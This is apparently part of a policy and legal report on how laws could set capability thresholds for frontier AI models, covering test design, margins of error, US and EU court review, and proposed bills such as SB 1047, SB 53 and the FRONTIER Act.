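*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a public threshold with classified test methods. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption, for which the government published limits on key length but kept its assessment methods secret. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face a review. Because the score depends on the test procedure, the procedure also has to be as public as possible.

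Sample tasks would make the prediction more reliable. Suppose an agency draws the sample at random from the same pool as 400 secret tasks, and a developer runs its model once on each sample task. For a model that solves about half the tasks, the two scores should usually differ by no more than these margins:

| Published sample tasks | 95% margin between sample and secret scores |
|---|---|
| 25 | ± 20 points |
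| 100 | ± 11 points |
| 400 | ± 7 points |

If the threshold were 60% and the agency published 100 sample tasks, a developer whose model scored 45% on the sample could be fairly confident that the duty wouldn't apply, but one whose model scored 55% could not. If the published tasks leaked into training, they would inflate the sample score, so the developer would be more likely to prepare unnecessarily than to be caught unprepared. For tasks too hazardous to publish, the agency could write harmless ones of similar difficulty, though it would have to check that models' scores on the harmless and hazardous tasks rose together.

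After the test, the developer should at least receive its model's score, the margin of error and the number of tasks the model passed in each category. Full transcripts would make errors easier to find, but they would also reveal the tasks. If the model runs on the developer's servers during the test, the tasks pass through those servers anyway. An agency that wants to reuse the tasks has to run the model on its own computers or get an auditable commitment from the developer not to keep the records.

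If a developer disputes its score, experts with security clearance could examine the hazardous tasks on its behalf. They could report which tasks were faulty and recalculate the result without describing the tasks to the company. This works less well for small developers with no cleared advisers, and for foreign developers, whose governments may object to sharing the models with an American intelligence agency.

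The Federation of American Scientists wants independent assessors to check every evaluation, whether or not a developer complains. It suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for income. The government would still make the final designation. But the centres would depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, the agency whose work they would be checking, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of developers. A statute could reduce this conflict by giving them separate funding and letting them report disagreements to Congress.

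De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly public figures on the number of reviews and their outcomes. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. That protects developers from indefinite delay, but it could let a dangerous model through because the agency was short of staff. For the most serious capabilities, a legislature might allow one short extension with a judge's approval.

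A public criterion would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5. If a published standard had stated which flaws mattered and what help a model had to give to cross the threshold, a cleared expert could have run Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on the same secret tasks and reported whether either crossed it.

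## Court review of thresholds set by agencies

A developer that knows the threshold, the procedure and its own score may still think the threshold is wrong and ask a court to strike it down. A US court would split that challenge into three questions and give the agency more leeway on the third than on the first two.

| Question | How the court decides it |
|---|---|
| May the agency set this threshold at all? | The court judges for itself, and expects clear authority for a major power |
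| Has the agency read the statute correctly? | The court judges for itself, but may find the agency's view persuasive |
| Does the evidence reasonably support the number? | The court asks only whether the agency's choice was reasonable and properly explained |

### Authority from Congress

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no federal agency had the power to license AI models, so Congress would have to give one that power.

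The nondelegation doctrine limits how much legislative power Congress can give to agencies. A statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a requirement that is usually easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Opponents of regulation hoped for a stricter test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned charges on telephone companies that subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Court upheld the charges by six votes to three. It held that Congress had made clear the policy the agency should pursue and the limits of its power, and did not also have to cap the amount in dollars.

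By that reasoning, Congress could tell an agency to identify models that materially raise the risk of attacks causing $1 billion in damage, and let the agency choose the test and the threshold score. A statute that covered "any model the agency considers dangerous" would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if the Court later adopted a stricter standard for such delegations.

Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have used the major questions doctrine to require clear authorisation from Congress before reading a statute to give an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three of them relied on the doctrine, while the other three used ordinary statutory interpretation, so the doctrine's reach remains contested.

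*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives an example of how the doctrine could affect AI. Suppose a licensing law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security define frontier models by "technical conditions" and update them. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of system reaches the same capabilities with far less training. If the bureau then switched to a capability threshold, a court could decide that Congress had never clearly authorised the expansion. A legislature that plans to start with compute and move to capability later should therefore mention capability in the original statute.

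### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still learn from the agency's view, particularly if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise and has stayed consistent over time.

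Under the majority opinion, courts still review an agency's policy choices and factual findings deferentially. The majority also accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. In one of its examples, a nuclear safety statute requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must define by regulation. When Congress delegates in this way, the court determines the limits of the agency's discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

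Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, predicted that courts would now play "a commanding role" in every field of regulation, and gave rules constraining AI as one example. She also doubted that courts could separate interpreting a statute from applying it. When an agency had to decide whether newsboys were "employees", it was partly deciding what "employee" means. Similarly, an agency that decides whether completing 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack shows that a model has a "dangerous capability" is partly deciding what that phrase means. A court could treat the agency's decision as a technical finding and defer to it, or treat it as a question of law and decide it independently.

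Commentators disagree about how much the ruling matters. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) says it significantly weakened agencies' authority, while the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) warns against overstating the ruling's effect. Its effect on a capability threshold depends largely on the wording of the statute. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, reports that in September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million against Verizon after finding that Congress had delegated some discretion to the regulator. But *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) says *Loper Bright* left open how courts should police such delegations.

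*What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* points out that *Chevron* concerned federal agencies' readings of federal statutes, so its overruling has little bearing on a state AI law. California's courts have long drawn a similar distinction, giving considerable deference to regulations that the legislature has authorised an agency to write and less to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model. If the legislature itself adopted a capability threshold, a developer could challenge it on constitutional grounds, but not on the ground that an agency had exceeded its powers.

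### From small motors to dangerous capabilities

In 2010 the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) sued, arguing that a small motor could have at most 1 horsepower, and in some designs less. The statute defined a small motor as a NEMA general-purpose motor built in a certain range of frame sizes, according to a standard that NEMA had published in 1987, but gave no limit in horsepower.

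In *National Electrical Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority thought the reference to NEMA's standard clearly covered only frame size, which depends on the height of the motor's shaft. Congress had stated horsepower limits elsewhere in the same law, so it could have stated one here. The department had also found that manufacturers sold motors of up to 3 horsepower in these frames as general-purpose motors. Under *Chevron*, the department's reading only had to be reasonable.

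The dissenting judge thought the standard governed the whole definition, and the standard's performance tables listed no small motor above 1 horsepower. Today a court would have to choose between these readings. *Legal Considerations* explains that the department could still argue that Congress implicitly let it define the term by telling it to set standards for small motors. That argument would probably be less likely to succeed than the *Chevron* argument was. The rule might still survive, because the majority's points about grammar and market practice could persuade a court that the department's reading was the best one.

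Now suppose a statute requires safeguards for any model with a "dangerous capability", and an agency interprets this as a score of at least 60% on a hacking test. The result could depend on a few more words:

| The statute says | What the developer can argue | The agency's position |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous capability", with no definition and no power to define it | The phrase means the ability to complete an attack on a defended network, which the test doesn't measure | Weak: it needs the court to agree that its reading is the best one |
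| The agency "shall take appropriate measures" against models with a dangerous capability | The agency may choose the measures, but not which models have the capability | Uncertain: the flexible word applies to the safeguards |
| "Dangerous capability, as defined by regulations of the agency" | The threshold is outside the limits Congress set, or the agency failed to justify it | Strong: the court mainly reviews the agency's reasons |

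In the first version, a judge can decide whether "dangerous" includes attacks on undefended networks, but cannot derive 60% from a dictionary or rule of grammar and has no good way to choose between 55% and 65%. Other legal questions remain even in the third version. If the statute covers a "model" and the agency tests the model with an elaborate harness, the developer can argue that the harness supplied the dangerous capability. Unless the statute or the agency's delegated power covers the harness, the court will decide that question itself.

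### Review of the number itself

Courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem and explain how the facts led to its choice. The court may not substitute its own number for the agency's.

The most favourable precedent for an AI agency is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear waste would release no radiation, although nobody could be sure of this. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent, partly because the commission had disclosed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its analysis. The Court said that a court must generally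 be "at its most deferential" when reviewing an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science.

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how an agency can lose that advantage. The Environmental Protection Agency had written a plan to reduce ozone pollution from 23 states, with limits that it considered cost-effective across the whole group. Commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, lower courts had suspended the plan's basis in 12 of the 23 states. Five justices suspended the plan because the agency had probably failed to answer the commenters' question adequately. An AI agency would face a similar problem if developers said during the comment period that a quarter of its hacking tasks were faulty, and it kept the 60% threshold without explaining why the threshold was still justified.

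A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court rejected a challenge to a 3,600-page environmental review of a planned railway in Utah. It told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of such a review. The law behind the review required the agency only to study environmental effects, not to reach any particular result. The ruling may therefore apply less strongly to a threshold that imposes costly duties on a company.

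These cases favour an agency that admits what it doesn't know. A confidence interval as wide as the biology trial's need not lead a court to strike down a reporting duty if the agency explains why it chose to be cautious, but leaving the interval out of its reasons would be riskier.

### Adopting a private body's index

An agency could avoid building its own test by adopting a private one. Federal agencies often incorporate private standards into their regulations, but Federal Register rules limit this to the edition that the register's director has approved, so later revisions don't become law automatically. A regulation could therefore name one edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but not whatever score Epoch AI publishes on a given day.

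The Constitution also limits how far private bodies can exercise government power. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company calculated figures used to set telephone charges. The Supreme Court saw no violation because the company only advised the agency, which set the charges itself. If an update to a privately published index could bring a new model under a legal duty without an agency decision, a court might see the publisher as the real regulator.

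A fixed edition has its own drawbacks, as the motor case showed. NEMA's 1987 standard limited general-purpose motors to open housings, which let outside air cool the motor, but a later edition also allowed enclosed ones. The environmental group Earthjustice wanted the department to regulate both types. The department refused because it considered itself bound by the 1987 edition. The Fourth Circuit deliberately left open whether the department could change its position. A statute that froze an AI benchmark without letting the agency replace it would risk the same dispute much sooner.

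The Fourth Circuit majority also gave no special weight to NEMA's reading of its own publication, because NEMA had an interest in the result. An AI company that helped write a benchmark could likewise expect little deference when it argued that its model had passed or failed.

### A developer just above the line

Suppose Congress has expressly told an agency to define a dangerous hacking capability, and the agency has set the threshold at solving 60% of 400 secret tasks. A developer's model solves 248 of them, or 62%, so the developer must add safeguards before release. The developer challenges the result on four grounds.

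The developer's lawyers first argue that a high score shows only that the model can attack unprotected targets, because the practice networks have no defenders. The agency replies that many hospitals and small companies are poorly protected, and that it used a risk model to estimate the damage. The developer is likely to lose if the agency included those estimates in its published reasons for the rule. If the agency produced them only after the developer sued, they come too late because, as the Fourth Circuit noted, a court may not uphold an agency's action on grounds that the agency did not rely on when it acted.

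The developer's lawyers then object to the elicitation because the testers removed the model's refusal training and spent $50,000 on fine-tuning, which no ordinary customer could do. The agency answers that someone who stole the weights could do both. If the regulation spells out these test conditions, the developer has to show that the regulation itself is unreasonable. If it requires only "appropriate elicitation", the developer can argue that the testers went further than the rule allowed, or further than testers went with its competitors' models.

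The developer's argument from the margin of error is weaker than it looks. With 400 tasks, the 95% interval around the 62% score runs from about 57% to 67%, so the true rate may be below the 60% threshold. The agency can reply that the rule applies to the measured score. If the law instead requires the true rate to be above 60%, the outcome depends on the standard of proof. Assuming that all rates were equally plausible before the test, there is about an 80% chance that the true rate exceeds 60%. That satisfies a "more likely than not" standard, but 95% certainty would require a score of about 64%. An agency could avoid most of this argument by stating its decision rule in advance.

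The developer's best chance may be to challenge the test record. If cleared experts find that the checks on 20 of the tasks the model passed accepted incomplete attacks, removing those tasks leaves 228 passes out of 380, exactly 60%. Removing one more would put the model below the threshold. The audits of SWE-bench Pro found errors in more than a quarter of its tasks, so 21 faulty tasks out of 400 is quite plausible. The agency would look for faulty tasks that the model had failed, since removing those would raise the score. If a court found that the agency had ignored credible evidence of such errors, it would probably send the case back for a new calculation instead of choosing a score itself.

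### Proof and expert evidence

The type of lawsuit determines who has to prove what, and whether experts ever appear before a judge:

| Proceeding | Burden | Role of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to the threshold | The developer must show that the rule is unlawful or unreasonable | They submit comments before the agency finalises the rule |
| Challenge to a finding about one model | The developer must show that the agency lacked adequate evidence or reasons | They submit reports to the agency before it decides |
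| Government lawsuit for a fine | The government must prove the violation, normally as more likely than not | Both sides' experts testify at trial |

In the first two proceedings, the court usually reads the record that the agency compiled and hears no new witnesses. A developer that finds a faulty task but doesn't mention it until the lawsuit may be unable to raise it then. If Congress required a formal hearing within the agency, the side seeking the order would normally have the burden of proof at that hearing.

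When the government sues for a fine, the judge also decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the testimony to be admitted. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), relevant factors include whether others have tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether standards control its use. A capability test would do well on standards if it followed a detailed procedure, but worse on error rates until government institutes compare their results on the same test. Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a company may have the right to a jury in some penalty cases, so the government might have to explain confidence intervals to jurors with no technical training.

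### Rebuttal and review in Europe

The EU requires more of the developer from the start. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the condition for high-impact capabilities. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

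The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer may request a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A claim that the original decision was wrong doesn't meet that test, so the developer should take it to the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The court examines questions of law in full but gives the Commission some latitude on complex technical judgements, provided that the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the conclusion.

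In 2025, the General Court decided a series of disputes about the Digital Services Act that resembled challenges to an Article 52 classification. No company had obtained a judgment on such a classification at that time. The online fashion shop Zalando challenged its designation as a very large platform, the category for services with at least 45 million monthly users. The Act applied to sales by outside merchants on Zalando's site but not to Zalando's own sales. Zalando estimated that it had about 30 million relevant users, based on the outside merchants' share of sales. The Commission counted all of the site's more than 83 million users.

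Zalando lost its appeal because it couldn't identify which users had seen the merchants' information, so the Commission could treat all users as exposed to it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). For some products, the page looked the same whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. The court also rejected Zalando's claim that the classification rules were too uncertain. heise online's *Classification as VLOP* reported that the company intended to continue its challenge.

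An AI developer could have the same problem if it claimed that its model was well behind the frontier but hadn't kept the test results to prove it. The approach makes sense where only the company can collect the data. It is less fair if the gap in evidence comes from the science, for example because nobody knows how well a model's score on a hacking test predicts real attacks.

The EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) records that Amazon had itself published a user count above 45 million. Its unsuccessful challenge therefore concerned the legality of the rules rather than the measurement. A developer that advertises a record benchmark score will similarly find it hard to deny the capability later.

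Meta and TikTok won their cases over the yearly fees that large platforms pay for supervision. The Commission had calculated their user numbers with a common method, using data from other companies, and attached the method to each fee decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains that the method was an essential element of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court found no error in the companies' obligation to pay. According to eucrim, it annulled the decisions but kept them in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

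The AI Act also lets the Commission change its thresholds and supplement its benchmarks through delegated acts. If the Commission introduced a decisive scoring method in a decision about one company's model, the company could cite the Meta and TikTok rulings to challenge the decision. It might not win, because those rulings depended on the specific wording of the fee provision. The Commission could avoid this argument by adopting the method separately before applying it to any company.

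### Wording that is easier to defend

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), which the Institute for Law & AI submitted to California's AI policy group, recommends that definitions track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible. Clarity and flexibility can conflict in court. A statute that fixes every detail leaves little to dispute but may prevent the agency from replacing a failed test, while a very broad statute raises doubts about whether Congress decided anything.

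A delegation that balances the two might read:

> The agency shall define "dangerous cyber capability" by regulation to identify models that materially increase the likelihood of attacks causing more than $1 billion in damage. It may use any test, score, amount of training compute or combination of these, and may replace one measure with another.

The first sentence gives the agency express authority and a limit. The second counters the argument that an agency that began with a compute threshold can't switch to a capability threshold. The regulation should then name the version of the test, the elicitation procedure and the decision rule, so that a developer can't reopen them whenever a model scores near the threshold.

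Congress also has to decide how long companies can challenge the threshold in court. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the usual six-year period for challenging a federal regulation starts when the regulation first harms the company that sues. A developer founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a threshold set in 2027. Congress could require all challenges to the regulation within 60 days, as it does for many environmental rules, and still let a developer contest a particular model's score later. It would have to say clearly that the deadline also applies when a developer sued for a fine argues in its defence that the regulation is invalid.

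A quick correction procedure within the agency would be a cheaper way to fix errors in a score than a lawsuit. The developer would have a few weeks to submit evidence of faulty tasks, and the agency would have to publish a response, or give one privately to cleared experts where the tasks are hazardous. This would correct simple mistakes and produce the record that a court needs to review the remaining disputes. If the law also requires a licence, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* advises stating when a developer becomes entitled to it, because from that point the government can't withdraw the licence without due process.

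The statute should also specify what happens if a court rejects a threshold. In the motor case, both sides accepted that if the larger motors fell outside the definition, the whole rule would have to be thrown out, because the department had included them in the calculations that justified it. An AI agency could reduce that risk by calculating the effects of each test separately and stating which duties should survive if a court rejected one of them. Congress could also make a compute threshold apply when a court rejects a test, as it would when a test expires.

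## Combining capability tests with compute and company size

A law that falls back on compute when a court rejects a test uses only one trigger at a time, but a legislature could also use both together. Coverage then depends on whether the drafters join them with "or", so that meeting either is enough, or with "and", so that a model must meet both.

Suppose there are 100 advanced models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 8 of the dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, while a capability test flags 9 dangerous and 9 harmless models. If the two triggers make their mistakes independently, the average results are:

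| Trigger | Dangerous models covered (of 10) | Harmless models covered (of 90) | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| Capability alone | 9 | 9 | 100 |
| Compute or capability | 9.8 | 25.2 | 74 |
| Compute and capability | 7.2 | 1.8 | 26 |

A rule that applies when a model meets either trigger suits a duty to report, where a false alarm does little harm. Requiring both triggers is better suited to a burdensome duty, but it misses more than a quarter of the dangerous models. The advantage of the either-trigger rule shrinks if both triggers miss the same models. That rule also requires a developer below the compute threshold to test its model to find out whether the law applies.

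### From "or" to "and" in California

California's vetoed SB 1047 originally joined its criteria for covered models with "or", but the final version used "and". The May 2024 version covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train or that seemed likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. As training methods improved, the second criterion would have caught capable models that needed fewer operations. But because it compared general performance, it could have missed a model that was unusually good at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

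The final version dropped the capability clause. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says the cost floor made no immediate difference, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. (Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million.) The floor would have mattered as computing became cheaper. If prices halve every 2.1 years, a run that cost $200 million in 2024 would cost $100 million in 2026, and soon afterwards the law would stop covering new models of that size, even though they would be just as capable. Starting in 2027, an agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed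 the cost floor.

The main definition in President Biden's revoked executive order was based on capability. It covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so, even if the public version had safeguards. The order told the Commerce Department to turn this definition into technical conditions for reporting, and applied a compute threshold until the department did so.

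### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU AI Act's legal standard is capability, and compute is only one form of evidence for it. Under Article 51, benchmarks and other technical tools can also show that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" defined in Article 3(64). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations therefore falls under the rules unless its developer rebuts the presumption, but models trained with less can also be covered. Since the definition compares models with the best current ones, the capability standard rises as models improve, while the 10^25 figure stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Over time, more developers whose models exceed that figure should have good grounds for rebuttal.

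When the Commission designates a model itself, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
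- the number of registered end users

The Annex assigns no weights to these criteria, so two officials could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. It also counts popularity, which is relevant to harms that grow with use but is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone attack a network.

The Commission could use a delegated act to update these criteria, or to add a named hacking test and a passing score, without new legislation. The Act names neither a test nor a score, and it is unclear whether the Commission has classified any model on capability alone.

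### When each company sets its own threshold

California's SB 53 uses capability indirectly, by requiring large developers to set their own capability thresholds in their risk frameworks. A company that fails to follow its framework can be fined.

This arrangement has advantages because a developer knows its models better than a legislature does and can replace an outdated test in weeks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

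The weakness is that each company defines its own threshold. In a July 2026 comparison, Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI had two thresholds for hacking ability and Anthropic had none. If both companies built models that could automate attacks on well-defended networks, California could fine OpenAI for skipping the safeguards it had promised at that level, but Anthropic would have no cyber threshold to violate. The law therefore exposes a company with a strict, exact threshold to more legal risk than one with a vague threshold, which gives companies a reason to be vague.

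### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

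Saxena describes that bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. But in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), coverage depends on compute, revenue and spending:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
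| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; commission a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

A company must meet all of a tier's conditions to fall within it. A laboratory that spent $2 billion but had no revenue would therefore not reach the middle tier. A company that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations would be outside the bill, however much it spent and whatever its models could do.

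A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise these figures by regulation but not lower them. Yet the bill directs the official to take into account advances in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute figure.

The bill takes capability into account through the companies' frameworks and the evaluators. As in California, large developers would set their own thresholds, but the Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for the frameworks. Those requirements might include a minimum standard for the thresholds, though the bill doesn't expressly say so.

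To get a licence to evaluate very large developers, an organisation would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate before granting the licence, and revoke it if technology made the methods obsolete. An evaluator might therefore replace an outdated benchmark without waiting for a new regulation. But two licensed evaluators could use different tests and reach different findings about equally capable models. Evaluators would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which requires the kind of harm estimate that risk modellers don't yet trust.

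Under the proposal described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an evaluator that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

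### Anthropic's draft and the new Congress

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model under the draft. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

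Evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but would not need a licence. Stanciuc quotes Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, who objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

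Requiring a court order would protect developers from an official who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons, a plausible worry after the export-control order against Anthropic's models in June. But the model would stay in use while the government prepared its case. A disputed test result might support a 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act but fail to persuade a court under Anthropic's draft. Even an undisputed high score would show only that a model could cause harm. Whether harm is imminent also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has.

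*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 3 November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors. According to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, it would also let stricter state laws remain in force, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan bill in November.

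None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

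### Choosing between compute, companies and capability

Compute works best as an inexpensive first filter for choosing which models to test. In the example at the start of this section, testing only the models above the compute threshold takes 26 tests instead of 100. Heim and Koessler favour this use, and Bommasani and colleagues, in their California expert report, likewise consider compute best combined with other metrics for most regulatory purposes.

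Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies rather than individual models. The trigger could be a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. They point to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047, which was vetoed that month.

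They also list questions that lawmakers have to answer when they write a compute threshold. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? If a deployed model keeps learning, does all the computing it uses count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, should the law cover new models that use it, even when they fall below the threshold? Each question has several reasonable answers, and states could choose different ones.

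Ball and Ramakrishnan are also sceptical of direct capability triggers. They think that researchers don't yet agree on which model properties are dangerous or how to measure them, and that one purpose of regulation is to gather evidence on both questions before the danger is clear. Many risks also come from a company's conduct, such as how it protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by its staff. A company-based trigger would have applied to OpenAI's research prototype before the Hugging Face break-in, without anyone having to predict how well the prototype could hack.

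The main objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply. The details of the financial test also matter. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that Anthropic's June framework covered developers of very large models that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a laboratory with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act's middle tier leaves out, if it spent enough in a single year.

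Representative Pramila Jayapal would use a company's value instead. Her proposed framework would require an AI company worth at least $1 billion to get approval from Congress to operate, but it doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company's value can also double because investors become more optimistic, even if its models stay the same.

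Direct capability triggers have the advantage of basing duties on how dangerous a model is, so they can cover a small company's dangerous model and exempt a large company's harmless one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

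The nuclear comparison supports a combined design better than one based only on capability. The Department of Energy first categorises a nuclear facility by how much radioactive material it holds, a quantity much like training compute. A later analysis of the material's form and how it could escape can change the category. A biosafety level usually applies to a known organism, whereas an AI agency would have to classify models that nobody has studied before.

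Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a legislative outline on 30 November that includes safety thresholds companies must meet before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. A ban is the most severe restriction a law can attach to a capability, so it would need the clearest definition and the most reliable test.

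### One model in a two-stage design

A two-stage law uses an easily measured trigger to require testing, then uses the test result to set the duties. The first stage should be broad, because the second can't catch models that were never tested. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a spending threshold covers 7 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the harmless ones. If the law tests every model that meets either the compute or the spending threshold, it tests about 42 models. On average, safeguards then apply to 8.5 dangerous models and 3.2 harmless ones, compared with 7.2 and 1.8 when only the compute threshold is used. The real improvement would be smaller, since companies that spend heavily also tend to use a lot of compute.

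A hypothetical company has spent $1.8 billion on AI in three years and is about to train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. It has never trained a larger one. The law requires testing if a company has spent at least $1 billion over three years or trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The designated hacking test has two thresholds. At 30%, the company must monitor for misuse and report regularly. At 60%, it must also add safeguards against hacking requests and restrict access. The safeguards apply unless the whole 95% interval is below 60%. The agency can block release only if the whole interval is above 60% and a separate test shows that the safeguards don't work.

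| Time | Evidence | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | $1.8 billion in spending | Notify the agency, protect the weights and prepare for testing |
| Midway through training | A checkpoint solves 160 of 400 tasks (40%) | Monitoring and reporting begin |
| End of training | The model solves 232 of 400 (58%) | Safeguards apply provisionally |
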